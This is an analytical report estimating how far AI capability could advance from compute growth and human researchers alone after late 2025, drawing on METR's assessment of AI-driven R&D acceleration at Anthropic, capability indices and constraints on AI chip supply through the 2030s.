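# How far compute scaling and human researchers alone could push AI capability

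## What does progress by compute and human researchers alone mean?

Progress by compute and human researchers alone is a counterfactual scenario in which chips, money, data and human ideas keep coming, but AI systems contribute no more to AI research than they did before late 2025. AI has improved because developers train models on ever larger computers, give them more data and keep finding better methods. For most of the field's history, people did all the research behind those methods. AI systems now do a growing part of it. They write code and run experiments at the companies that build them, which speeds up work on their successors.

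The question matters because politicians and at least one company want to restrict AI research by AI. Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to improve the next one (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Anthropic has voluntarily begun with 14 days, which *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) dismisses as hopelessly short. How long such rules would delay advanced AI depends on how quickly it could be built without automated research. A ban would delay it by only two years if bigger computers and human ideas would produce the same systems two years later, but by far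 more if they would need until the 2040s. The effect of the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar depends less on the answer, since it would pause the development of advanced AI by any route (ABC News, 2026, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*).

### How developers make a model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, goes through two main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and other data. Each wrong prediction slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, and after trillions of adjustments the predictions become good. Researchers score the result by its pretraining loss, where lower is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses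 the information in text.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of software, and the training procedure rewards success, so that whatever led to a good result becomes more likely. According to Kaplan, this is where a model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. RL can greatly affect capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to RL.

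Running the finished model is called inference. Every answer takes some computation, and working through a problem at length takes more. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study of where current trends lead, points out that systems already gained from extra computation during inference before RL made the gain much larger.

### What goes into progress

Engineers measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. R&D compute is all the computing a developer uses to make models, including failed runs and the small experiments that precede a large run. It excludes inference, the computing used to serve users. A developer can therefore enlarge its biggest training run for a while without new chips by taking capacity from experiments or customers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates R&D and inference compute separately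 for the five largest developers. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the computing each developer uses rather than owns, because some rent capacity from other companies.

Another input is data, which includes text and images that people made and, increasingly, "synthetic" data that models produce. The inputs also include algorithms, the methods that turn computation and data into a capable model, and the researchers who look for better ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the researchers' work into stages. They think up ideas and decide which to pursue, design experiments (which includes writing code and assembling datasets), run them, and analyse the results. Running a large experiment takes skill, because someone has to spread it over many machines, watch for signs of failure and step in when it goes wrong.

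These inputs depend on one another. Epoch AI treats compute as the main driver. It argues that the most valuable new methods have been those that let developers use more compute, and that researchers seem to need large amounts of it to discover such methods. It also calls the role of compute a key uncertainty, since capabilities could improve faster than it projects if compute turns out not to be the bottleneck. Even if the number of human researchers stayed the same in the counterfactual, more chips would let each of them run more and larger experiments, so their productivity could still rise.

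Algorithmic progress means that a model reaches the same capability with less training compute. Effective compute combines this gain with growth in the physical compute used for training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and later trains another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, using new methods from its researchers that need only a third of the compute for any given capability. The second run is equivalent to a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP with the old methods. Tripling both physical compute and algorithmic efficiency has therefore multiplied effective compute by 9.

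*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which presents the findings of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that some companies track algorithmic progress by measuring how much compute they need to reach a fixed training loss. However, GPT-4o and o3 would look about equal if judged by pretraining loss alone, so it is better to define progress by capability, even though capability is harder to measure. Compute and algorithmic efficiency both keep growing when people do the research, but it is an open question how fast algorithmic efficiency grows when only people are looking for improvements.

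### The research loop, and three places to cut it

In an automated research loop, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than a human would set off an "intelligence explosion".

A feedback loop does not always make progress accelerate. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates the condition for acceleration with a small example. Suppose 200 units of accumulated input yield 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output goes back in as new input. Input then grows by 1%. Once it has doubled to 400, an output of 40 keeps growth at 1%, while an output of 80 raises it to 2%. Progress therefore accelerates only if doubling the input more than doubles the output. If it less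 than doubles the output, AI help still speeds up research, but each further doubling takes longer than the last. Forethought thinks software research alone is about as likely as not to meet the condition for acceleration.

The simplest way to define progress without the loop is to allow no AI help at all, but this definition is hard to use. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company have relied on chatbots for short pieces of code since about 2023. Companies throughout the industry also use models to filter training data and grade answers. Some people at the Georgetown workshop saw using such tools as no stranger than using a modern programming language instead of machine code. A laboratory without any of these tools would be slower than the laboratories of 2024, and nobody has measured how much slower, so past trends would be a poor guide to its progress.

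At the other end, AI could do nearly all of the work while people choose the questions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks that this is probably where its own work is heading. It sounds like human research, but it could be very fast. In a demonstration from April 2026, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models took on a problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97%, in 800 hours of combined work and for about $18,000 of compute, and people did little besides choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules. (The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.)

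Anthropic argues from cases like this that automation would compound even if AI never learned to choose good research questions, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The main counterargument is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the part of a process nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. Human code review has already become such a bottleneck at Anthropic. I don't need to settle this here, because either way the speed of progress depends on how good the AI is, which makes the arrangement a partly automated loop.

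Frozen help lies between the two: researchers keep the AI tools of some past date and get no better ones. This version is useful because people have already worked this way, so growth rates from the years before that date are direct evidence of how fast AI would progress under it. The closest proposal in current policy debate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies should use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Under that rule the tools would still improve, but nine months late. Amodei's waiting period is also a delay, and a shorter one. The frozen version therefore indicates an upper limit on what such delays could achieve.

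In the rest of this report, "human-only path" means that from the end of 2026, people do AI research with no more help from AI than they had before late 2025. They keep the models and methods that already exist.

### Hard cases

A workable test for doubtful cases is to ask who does the research, meaning who picks the idea, designs the experiment, gets the code to work and interprets the result. Using a model as raw material or as a measuring instrument in a procedure that people designed is part of the method.

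Researchers on the human-only path may use the chatbots and early coding agents of 2025, but not the agents of 2026, which work for hours and delegate tasks to other agents. The difference is large. Claude's share of the code added to Anthropic's codebase was in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026. Lines of code per engineer were flat from 2021 to 2024 and then rose eightfold, though Anthropic warns that this measure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

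Training data written by models is harder to classify. In RL, a model learns from its own attempts, so banning all such data would rule out RL itself. The human-only path therefore has to allow it, even when the model that writes the data is new. The limit applies to designing the tasks. One company employee told the Georgetown workshop in July 2025 that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, far more than he could have built himself. Engineers on the human-only path can keep doing that with similarly capable tools, but they cannot use a 2030 model that invents better environments than any person would. Even with this limit, a better model may write better training data for its successor with no research in between. Trends from before late 2025 include some of that effect, but it could grow stronger.

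Much the same applies to a model that grades another model. Toner and colleagues report that developers use models this way on a massive scale to filter data and mark solutions. The model is an instrument if people write the criteria and it applies them to a million answers, but it is doing research if it reads the results of last week's experiments and decides which idea gets the next thousand chips. This could happen soon. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

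The human-only path excludes chips designed by AI. Toner and colleagues count hardware design as AI research, and Forethought describes a separate feedback loop in which AI designs better chips that are then used to train better AI. The freeze therefore applies to chip designers too. The path still allows robots that build or run chip factories and AI products whose revenue pays for more chips, because neither does research.

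### Why the starting date matters

Late 2025 is a reasonable point at which to hold AI's help with research fixed, because the pace of research seems to have changed around then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

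The path begins a year later, at the end of 2026, and by then AI had helped to build the best models. Those models and the methods behind them would still be available, so the human-only path starts from a higher point than people would have reached on their own, then continues at a slower rate than today's. A developer that moves at double its old pace for a year ends that year one extra year ahead. AI accounts for only part of the doubling, so the head start it provides is roughly something under a year. Without that boost, people would have reached each point on the path later by about that much.

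A real freeze would also disrupt the laboratories. By the spring of 2026, one Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months, and people in that position would need time to get back into practice. The definition leaves out this delay, so the path looks slightly faster than it would be.

### How capable is "superhuman"?

AI can be superhuman in some fields and mediocre in others. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, made it about 52 times as fast on average. But Anthropic still saw large gaps between its models and people in choosing which goals to pursue.

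A broadly superhuman system is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call a system that meets this standard "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The standard is higher than the one for the general intelligence Epoch AI discusses, which would only have to match a skilled human at any cognitive task.

The ability to replace AI researchers is a separate measure of AI capability. Lifland and colleagues put the threshold roughly at the point where a company would choose its automated researchers with no humans over the world's best human researchers with no AI. Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about whether such a system would also excel in other fields. Some found it self-evident that it would. Others expected it to need costly data from each new field, or slow trial and error in the physical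 world, before it could do much in medicine or manufacturing.

If AI can be used to automate AI research, it would probably replace human researchers before it became broadly superhuman, and this would speed up all later progress. In the human-only scenario, a model could become good enough to replace the researchers without changing the pace of research, because the scenario assumes that people still do the work. Broadly superhuman AI would then have to come from more compute and people's new ideas.

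## How fast was AI improving before it sped up its own research?

From March 2024 to October 2025, when people still did nearly all AI research, the best models gained roughly 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the length of software task they could complete doubled about every four months. Before 2024, both measures improved about half as fast. After October 2025, the rate of improvement of Anthropic's models about doubled again. A projection of progress by human researchers alone has to assume that one of these rates continues, and the right choice depends on what caused each change.

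### Two measures of capability

A single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) is useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones get nearly everything right. ECI avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the method for a mathematics index built the same way. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a slope a, which measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The probability of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

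A model whose ability equals the difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. With a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 140, a model at 130 would succeed 27% of the time and a model at 150 would succeed 73%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once. ECI uses whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Because some models have scores on both old and new benchmarks, the fit can put models from 2022 and 2026 on one scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at about 130 and GPT-5 is at about 150.

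ECI's weakness is that a point does not correspond to any amount of work, so a ten-point gain in usefulness might be small or enormous. The trend may also look straighter than it should. dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread, that people design new benchmarks in reaction to what current models can do, and developers train models in reaction to benchmarks.

METR's time horizon uses a more natural unit, the time a task takes a person. METR has people with the right expertise do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of success against human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only a little over one hour at 80%. The 12 hours is how long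 the work would take a person, not how long the model works, and it does not mean the model can be trusted with a 12-hour job. Most of the tasks METR was using at the time took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the longest horizons depended on very few tasks.

Both measures favour work that a computer can mark, which is also the work that RL improves most easily. In November 2026 METR added some tasks that need judgement. One was to design new evaluations for METR, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

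*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam inferred from ECI were 33 times OpenAI's real one and 41 times Google's. This gap need not affect the baseline, because a measure can be far too high and still grow at the right rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. Four months is a short record, but if the pattern holds, the speeds in this section are too high for messy work, with or without AI doing research.

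### The record up to late 2025

In METR's data, the time horizon was about 2 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, and about an hour for the best model in March 2025. The horizon doubled nearly 11 times in those 73 months, or once every seven months. This was the trend METR first published, and many forecasts still use it.

By then progress had already sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revised estimates METR released in early 2026, puts growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. ECI shows a similar break. GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), a gain of about 17 points a year.

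Epoch AI checked whether this break was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the record, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and scored each by how well it predicted the results of later models left out of the fit. On ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index, the best was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, started with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, an index from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Its index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

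People produced this acceleration, so it belongs in the human-only baseline, but it may not last. Within a few months, developers spent more on RL, models wrote out their reasoning, and users paid for more inference. Such changes can give a large boost that later runs out. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer can increase it 100-fold while only doubling total compute. After that, RL can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason, and dprkay thinks RL's share is now so high that it may be impossible to double again.

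So far the time horizon shows no such slowdown. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that it is doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks that have checkable answers. The horizon shows no further speed-up either, since doubling every 3.6 months is equivalent to growing tenfold a year. This is odd if AI has doubled the pace of research, because a steady gain in ECI points normally goes with a steady doubling of the horizon, so gaining twice as many points a year should have cut the doubling time to about two months. One likely reason is that the update covers public models from every developer, while the evidence for a doubled pace of research comes from one company and partly from models it has not released.

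### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most direct evidence on whether AI has sped up its own development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, staffing and AI use. Lorica notes that it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models.

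Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore have METR's conclusion, one of the weaker arguments for it, and METR's warning that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

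The public argument is based on AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement that the pace has doubled also draws on the redacted material, and it covers only well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

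Anthropic's own estimate was close to this. In a public report in August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

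When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make a comparison across companies unfair to Anthropic. The first possibility is a problem for a baseline because the human-only path concerns the best models from any developer. If Anthropic spent part of 2026 catching up, its trend overstates how fast the frontier moved.

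The doubling also depends on the assumed shape of the acceleration. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out, since adding them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. dprkay redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper line afterwards, and found that a slope only 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. dprkay thinks the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. METR's recent trend in those graphs is about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the period before October 2025.

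### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

The AI Futures Project converted METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration into a 1.7-fold speed-up attributable to AI. If the old pace was 1 and the present pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives about 1.7. Treating the causes as factors that multiply gives nearly the same result, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The size of the speed-up surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching it by November was under 4% in even their most aggressive model.

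To double the overall pace of AI progress, AI would have to make researchers much more than twice as fast, because better algorithms are only one source of progress and researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers would need to work about ten times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure nearer five. Anthropic staff report working about twelve times as fast, which is consistent with a doubling, but people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

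A randomized trial gives a smaller but more reliable estimate. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial was a pilot on one well-defined task and had no group working without AI, but it shows that AI help improved a lot within 2026.

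*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a comment thread that has run since 2024, offers a rival explanation. The frontier sped up in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster when OpenAI scaled up RL for reasoning. Anthropic's models showed a similar break only in late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled and then stayed steady. Nobody credits coding agents with the first break, because agents were not good enough in 2024. The second break may be the same improvement, made later at Anthropic.

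This would explain why the acceleration is so much smaller when METR includes everyone. It also fits METR's view that other causes mattered more in late 2025. One objection is that Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as early as February 2025, although it may have scaled up RL only later. METR looked at Anthropic's internal data on RL and still thinks that AI accounts for most of the acceleration today, but outsiders cannot check its reasons. Both explanations predict a steady faster slope, so the public graph cannot be used to tell them apart. dprkay found that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. dprkay also found a third who preferred a non-AI explanation that Anthropic had redacted.

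### Tadepalli's objection

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI sped up Anthropic's researchers but argues that METR attributes too much of the company's acceleration to AI. If AI lets researchers produce twice as many ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, and this extra compute causes part of the acceleration.

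His model, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. If AI doubles the effective labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the company also doubles R&D compute, progress speeds up by a further factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, for a combined factor of 2. AI therefore gets 55% of the credit and compute gets 45%. Applying this split to the 80% that METR assigns to AI gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute, with 20% left for other causes.

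METR's report does not rule this out. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that finding covers only the runs that produce finished models, and a company can expand its experiments without making those runs grow faster. Some staff METR interviewed described what Tadepalli has in mind. One said that people can now try ten ideas at once and see what works, and another said that only ideas and compute still hold them back. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, collects these remarks.

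The weakest assumption is that each additional unit of compute costs the same. Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers, so each addition probably costs more than the last. The company would then expand its experiments less, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. Tadepalli calculates that this share returns to 80% only if each doubling of compute raises its marginal cost about 2.5-fold. That seems steep, but competition for chips was severe in 2026, and a smaller rise would still move the share well above 44%.

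Spending data do not settle whether growth in compute explains the acceleration. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But compute was already growing fast before October 2025, so it can explain an acceleration only if compute for experiments grew even faster after that date. Total spending cannot show whether it did, because the total includes the cost of serving customers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. Customers may therefore have used a rising share of the chips, leaving a smaller share for experiments.

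The objection also matters less for the human-only path than it first appears. Tadepalli asks how to divide the credit between AI and compute, but the human-only path depends on what would happen without AI's extra help. In his account, Anthropic bought the additional R&D compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. Without that help, there would be fewer ideas to test and less reason to pay for testing them, so most of the 36% would disappear too. The distinction matters more for policy, and Tadepalli concludes that regulators should prefer limits on R&D compute.

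### The pace without AI's help

The table gives the pace on the human-only path under each explanation, taking METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic as correct.

| What caused the acceleration | Pace without AI's extra help (March 2024 to October 2025 = 1) | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI caused 80% of it (METR) | 1.2 | 18 |
| AI caused 44%, and the extra R&D compute disappears with it (Tadepalli) | 1.2 | 18 |
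| AI caused 44%, and the extra R&D compute stays (Tadepalli) | about 1.5 | 22 |
| RL for reasoning arrived late, and AI caused none of it (nostalgebraist) | about 2 | 29 |

The best baseline is 15 to 18 points a year. The upper figure includes the part of the acceleration that METR does not attribute to AI. The lower figure assumes that this part was temporary, as it would be if it came from a burst of hiring. If the figure of 1.4 for all developers is more accurate than 2, METR's split leaves a pace of only about 1.1, which is within the same range. A reasonable high case is 22 points a year, because developers with plenty of money might keep buying computers for experiments even when their researchers are slower. If the gains from scaling up RL run out and nothing replaces them, progress could fall back to its pre-2024 pace of around 8 points a year. All these rates assume that compute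 keeps growing about as fast as it has.

Extending the 2026 trend of 29 points a year without adjustment would give a gain of 116 points between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, compared with 60 to 72 at the baseline rate. The difference equals three or more years of progress at the old pace, and if METR is right, most of it would come from AI doing research.

Extending 2026's pace of progress in a straight line also assumes more AI help than there was in 2026. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and at double the pace they use them up twice as fast. Cotra points out that AI's help would have to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace, because the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. A forecaster who extends the line for four years therefore assumes four years of steadily improving automated researchers, even if the calculation includes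 no feedback loop. Lifland and colleagues extend the recent pace and get an AI that can replace the best human researchers by the end of 2027, a forecast that makes sense only if AI keeps doing research.

The time horizon needs much less correction. It was already doubling about every 3.6 months in early 2026, when nearly all the models in the record predated the agents that now do research. A doubling about every four months is therefore a fair baseline for checkable software tasks. Using the older figure of seven months would leave out reasoning models, which people developed with very little help from AI.

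## How many AI chips could be made through the 2030s?

The baseline of 15 to 18 ECI points a year assumes that compute keeps growing about as fast as it has. Chip factories probably cannot sustain that for long. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, but 1.3- to 1.8-fold is more likely in the 2030s. Part of today's growth comes from factories switching capacity from phone and computer chips to AI chips, and they can switch that capacity only once.

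### The supply chain

Making an AI chip starts with printing very fine circuits on silicon discs called wafers. This takes machines that print with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses them to make about 90% of the world's leading-edge wafers, which contain the logic dies that do a chip's arithmetic. These dies need very fast memory beside them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which they make by stacking memory dies. In the last step, called advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin, densely wired layer of silicon.

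Making AI chips on existing production lines takes a few months. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. New production lines take far longer to build, especially for the early stages of the supply chain.

Packaging has been the easiest step to expand. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used nearly all of the available capacity. The shortage eased within about a year.

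Memory then became the limit, and it still is. The four designers used nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue through 2027. Memory makers can convert some ordinary memory lines to HBM, but beyond that they need new plants and more EUV machines. SK Hynix's customers have reportedly offered to pay for both. If the shortage ends in 2027, the industry will have taken nearly three years to catch up. ASML's order book suggests that memory makers are now expanding faster than logic makers. Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's July earnings call, reports that sales are expected to grow in 2026 by over 75% for memory-related equipment and over 25% for advanced logic equipment.

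A new plant for leading-edge wafers takes at least a year and a half. 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that in October 2026 TSMC announced an extra plant for its 3-nanometre process, which is due to start production in the first half of 2028. The company has finished the building for its second Arizona plant but is still installing equipment, and it expects to start production in the third quarter of 2027. It plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, adds that TSMC expects to double output from its newest, 2-nanometre process in 2027. Even so, TSMC's chairman could not say whether the gap between demand and supply would widen or narrow.

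Every new leading-edge plant needs EUV machines. ASML can make around 65 current-generation machines this year, plans 30% more for 2027 and is studying another 30% for 2028, which would bring output to about 110 (ASML, 2026). Customers have already booked nearly everything through 2027 (Euronext, *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*). In September, ASML was looking for ways to exceed 110 in 2028 (KSL, *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*). A month later, its chief executive said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would still fall short, and that some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030 (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). Since ASML is settling its 2028 output now, it takes about two years to build more machines in response to extra demand. Chipmakers then have to install them, so a decision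 to expand in 2027 might produce more wafers around 2030.

Wafer supply has not limited AI chip production so far, because AI has needed only a small share of it. In 2025 the four designers used over 90% of the world's packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of leading-edge logic wafers. When they wanted more wafers, they could outbid phone makers and have the chips within months. Getting more this way becomes harder as AI's share of wafers rises. By about 2030 the main limit will probably be the supply of leading-edge wafers, which in turn is limited by the number of EUV machines. Memory could also become scarce again, since making it requires the same machines.

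### How fast supply is growing

Epoch AI measures chip supply in H100-equivalents. Its *AI chip sales* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak rate of 8-bit operations of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip with 2.3 times that rate counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* as of 29 October 2026. In 2023 the rate was about sixfold a year. There are signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

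These figures cover new chips. The stock of all AI chips sold had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by about the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock will grow at the same rate. If sales growth suddenly fell to 1.25 times a year, the stock would still grow by a factor of 1.75 in the first year and about 1.5 in the second, because each year's sales would still be large relative to all earlier sales. A slowdown in chip production would therefore affect developers gradually, over several years.

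### Three sources of growth

The supply of AI computing power can grow because the industry makes more leading-edge silicon, because AI gets a larger share of it, or because each piece of silicon does more work. Chip counts mix these up and ignore chip size, so the area of silicon is a better measure of what the factories have to supply. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, up about 31% from 4.5 million in 2025, but the chips are also getting bigger. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips joins two large logic dies, so it uses about twice as much wafer area as a chip with one.

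*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which the AI Futures Project published with its *AI 2027* scenario, uses this measure. It splits the expected growth in AI computing power, 2.25 times a year, into 1.65 times as much AI silicon and 1.35 times as much computing power from the same area.

Much of the recent growth in AI silicon has come from AI chips taking a larger share of advanced chip production. Dean estimated that they used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's two leading processes in 2023. If that is right, and Epoch AI's 12% for 2025 is comparable, the share quadrupled in two years, enough to double the supply of AI silicon each year even without new plants.

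The share cannot keep growing like that. Going from 12% to 50% by 2030 would multiply AI's supply by about four, or 1.33 times a year. From 50%, the most it could do is double once more, and only if nobody else got any leading-edge chips. After that, the supply of AI silicon could grow only as fast as the industry adds capacity. TSMC may already be some way along this path. Yicai reports that high-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones only 21%. (Revenue is a rough guide to wafers, because AI chips cost more and the category also includes ordinary processors.)

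Better chips could keep adding to growth for much longer, but perhaps not at 1.35 times a year. Nvidia's Rubin chips use a process that fits about 224 million transistors on a square millimetre. Its Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly fit over 500 million in the same area by stacking two layers of logic. Each layer would hold a little over 250 million per square millimetre, an improvement of about an eighth in two years. Two stacked dies use twice as much wafer as one, so stacking makes a chip more powerful without easing a shortage of wafers. Most of the gain per wafer therefore has to come from better designs.

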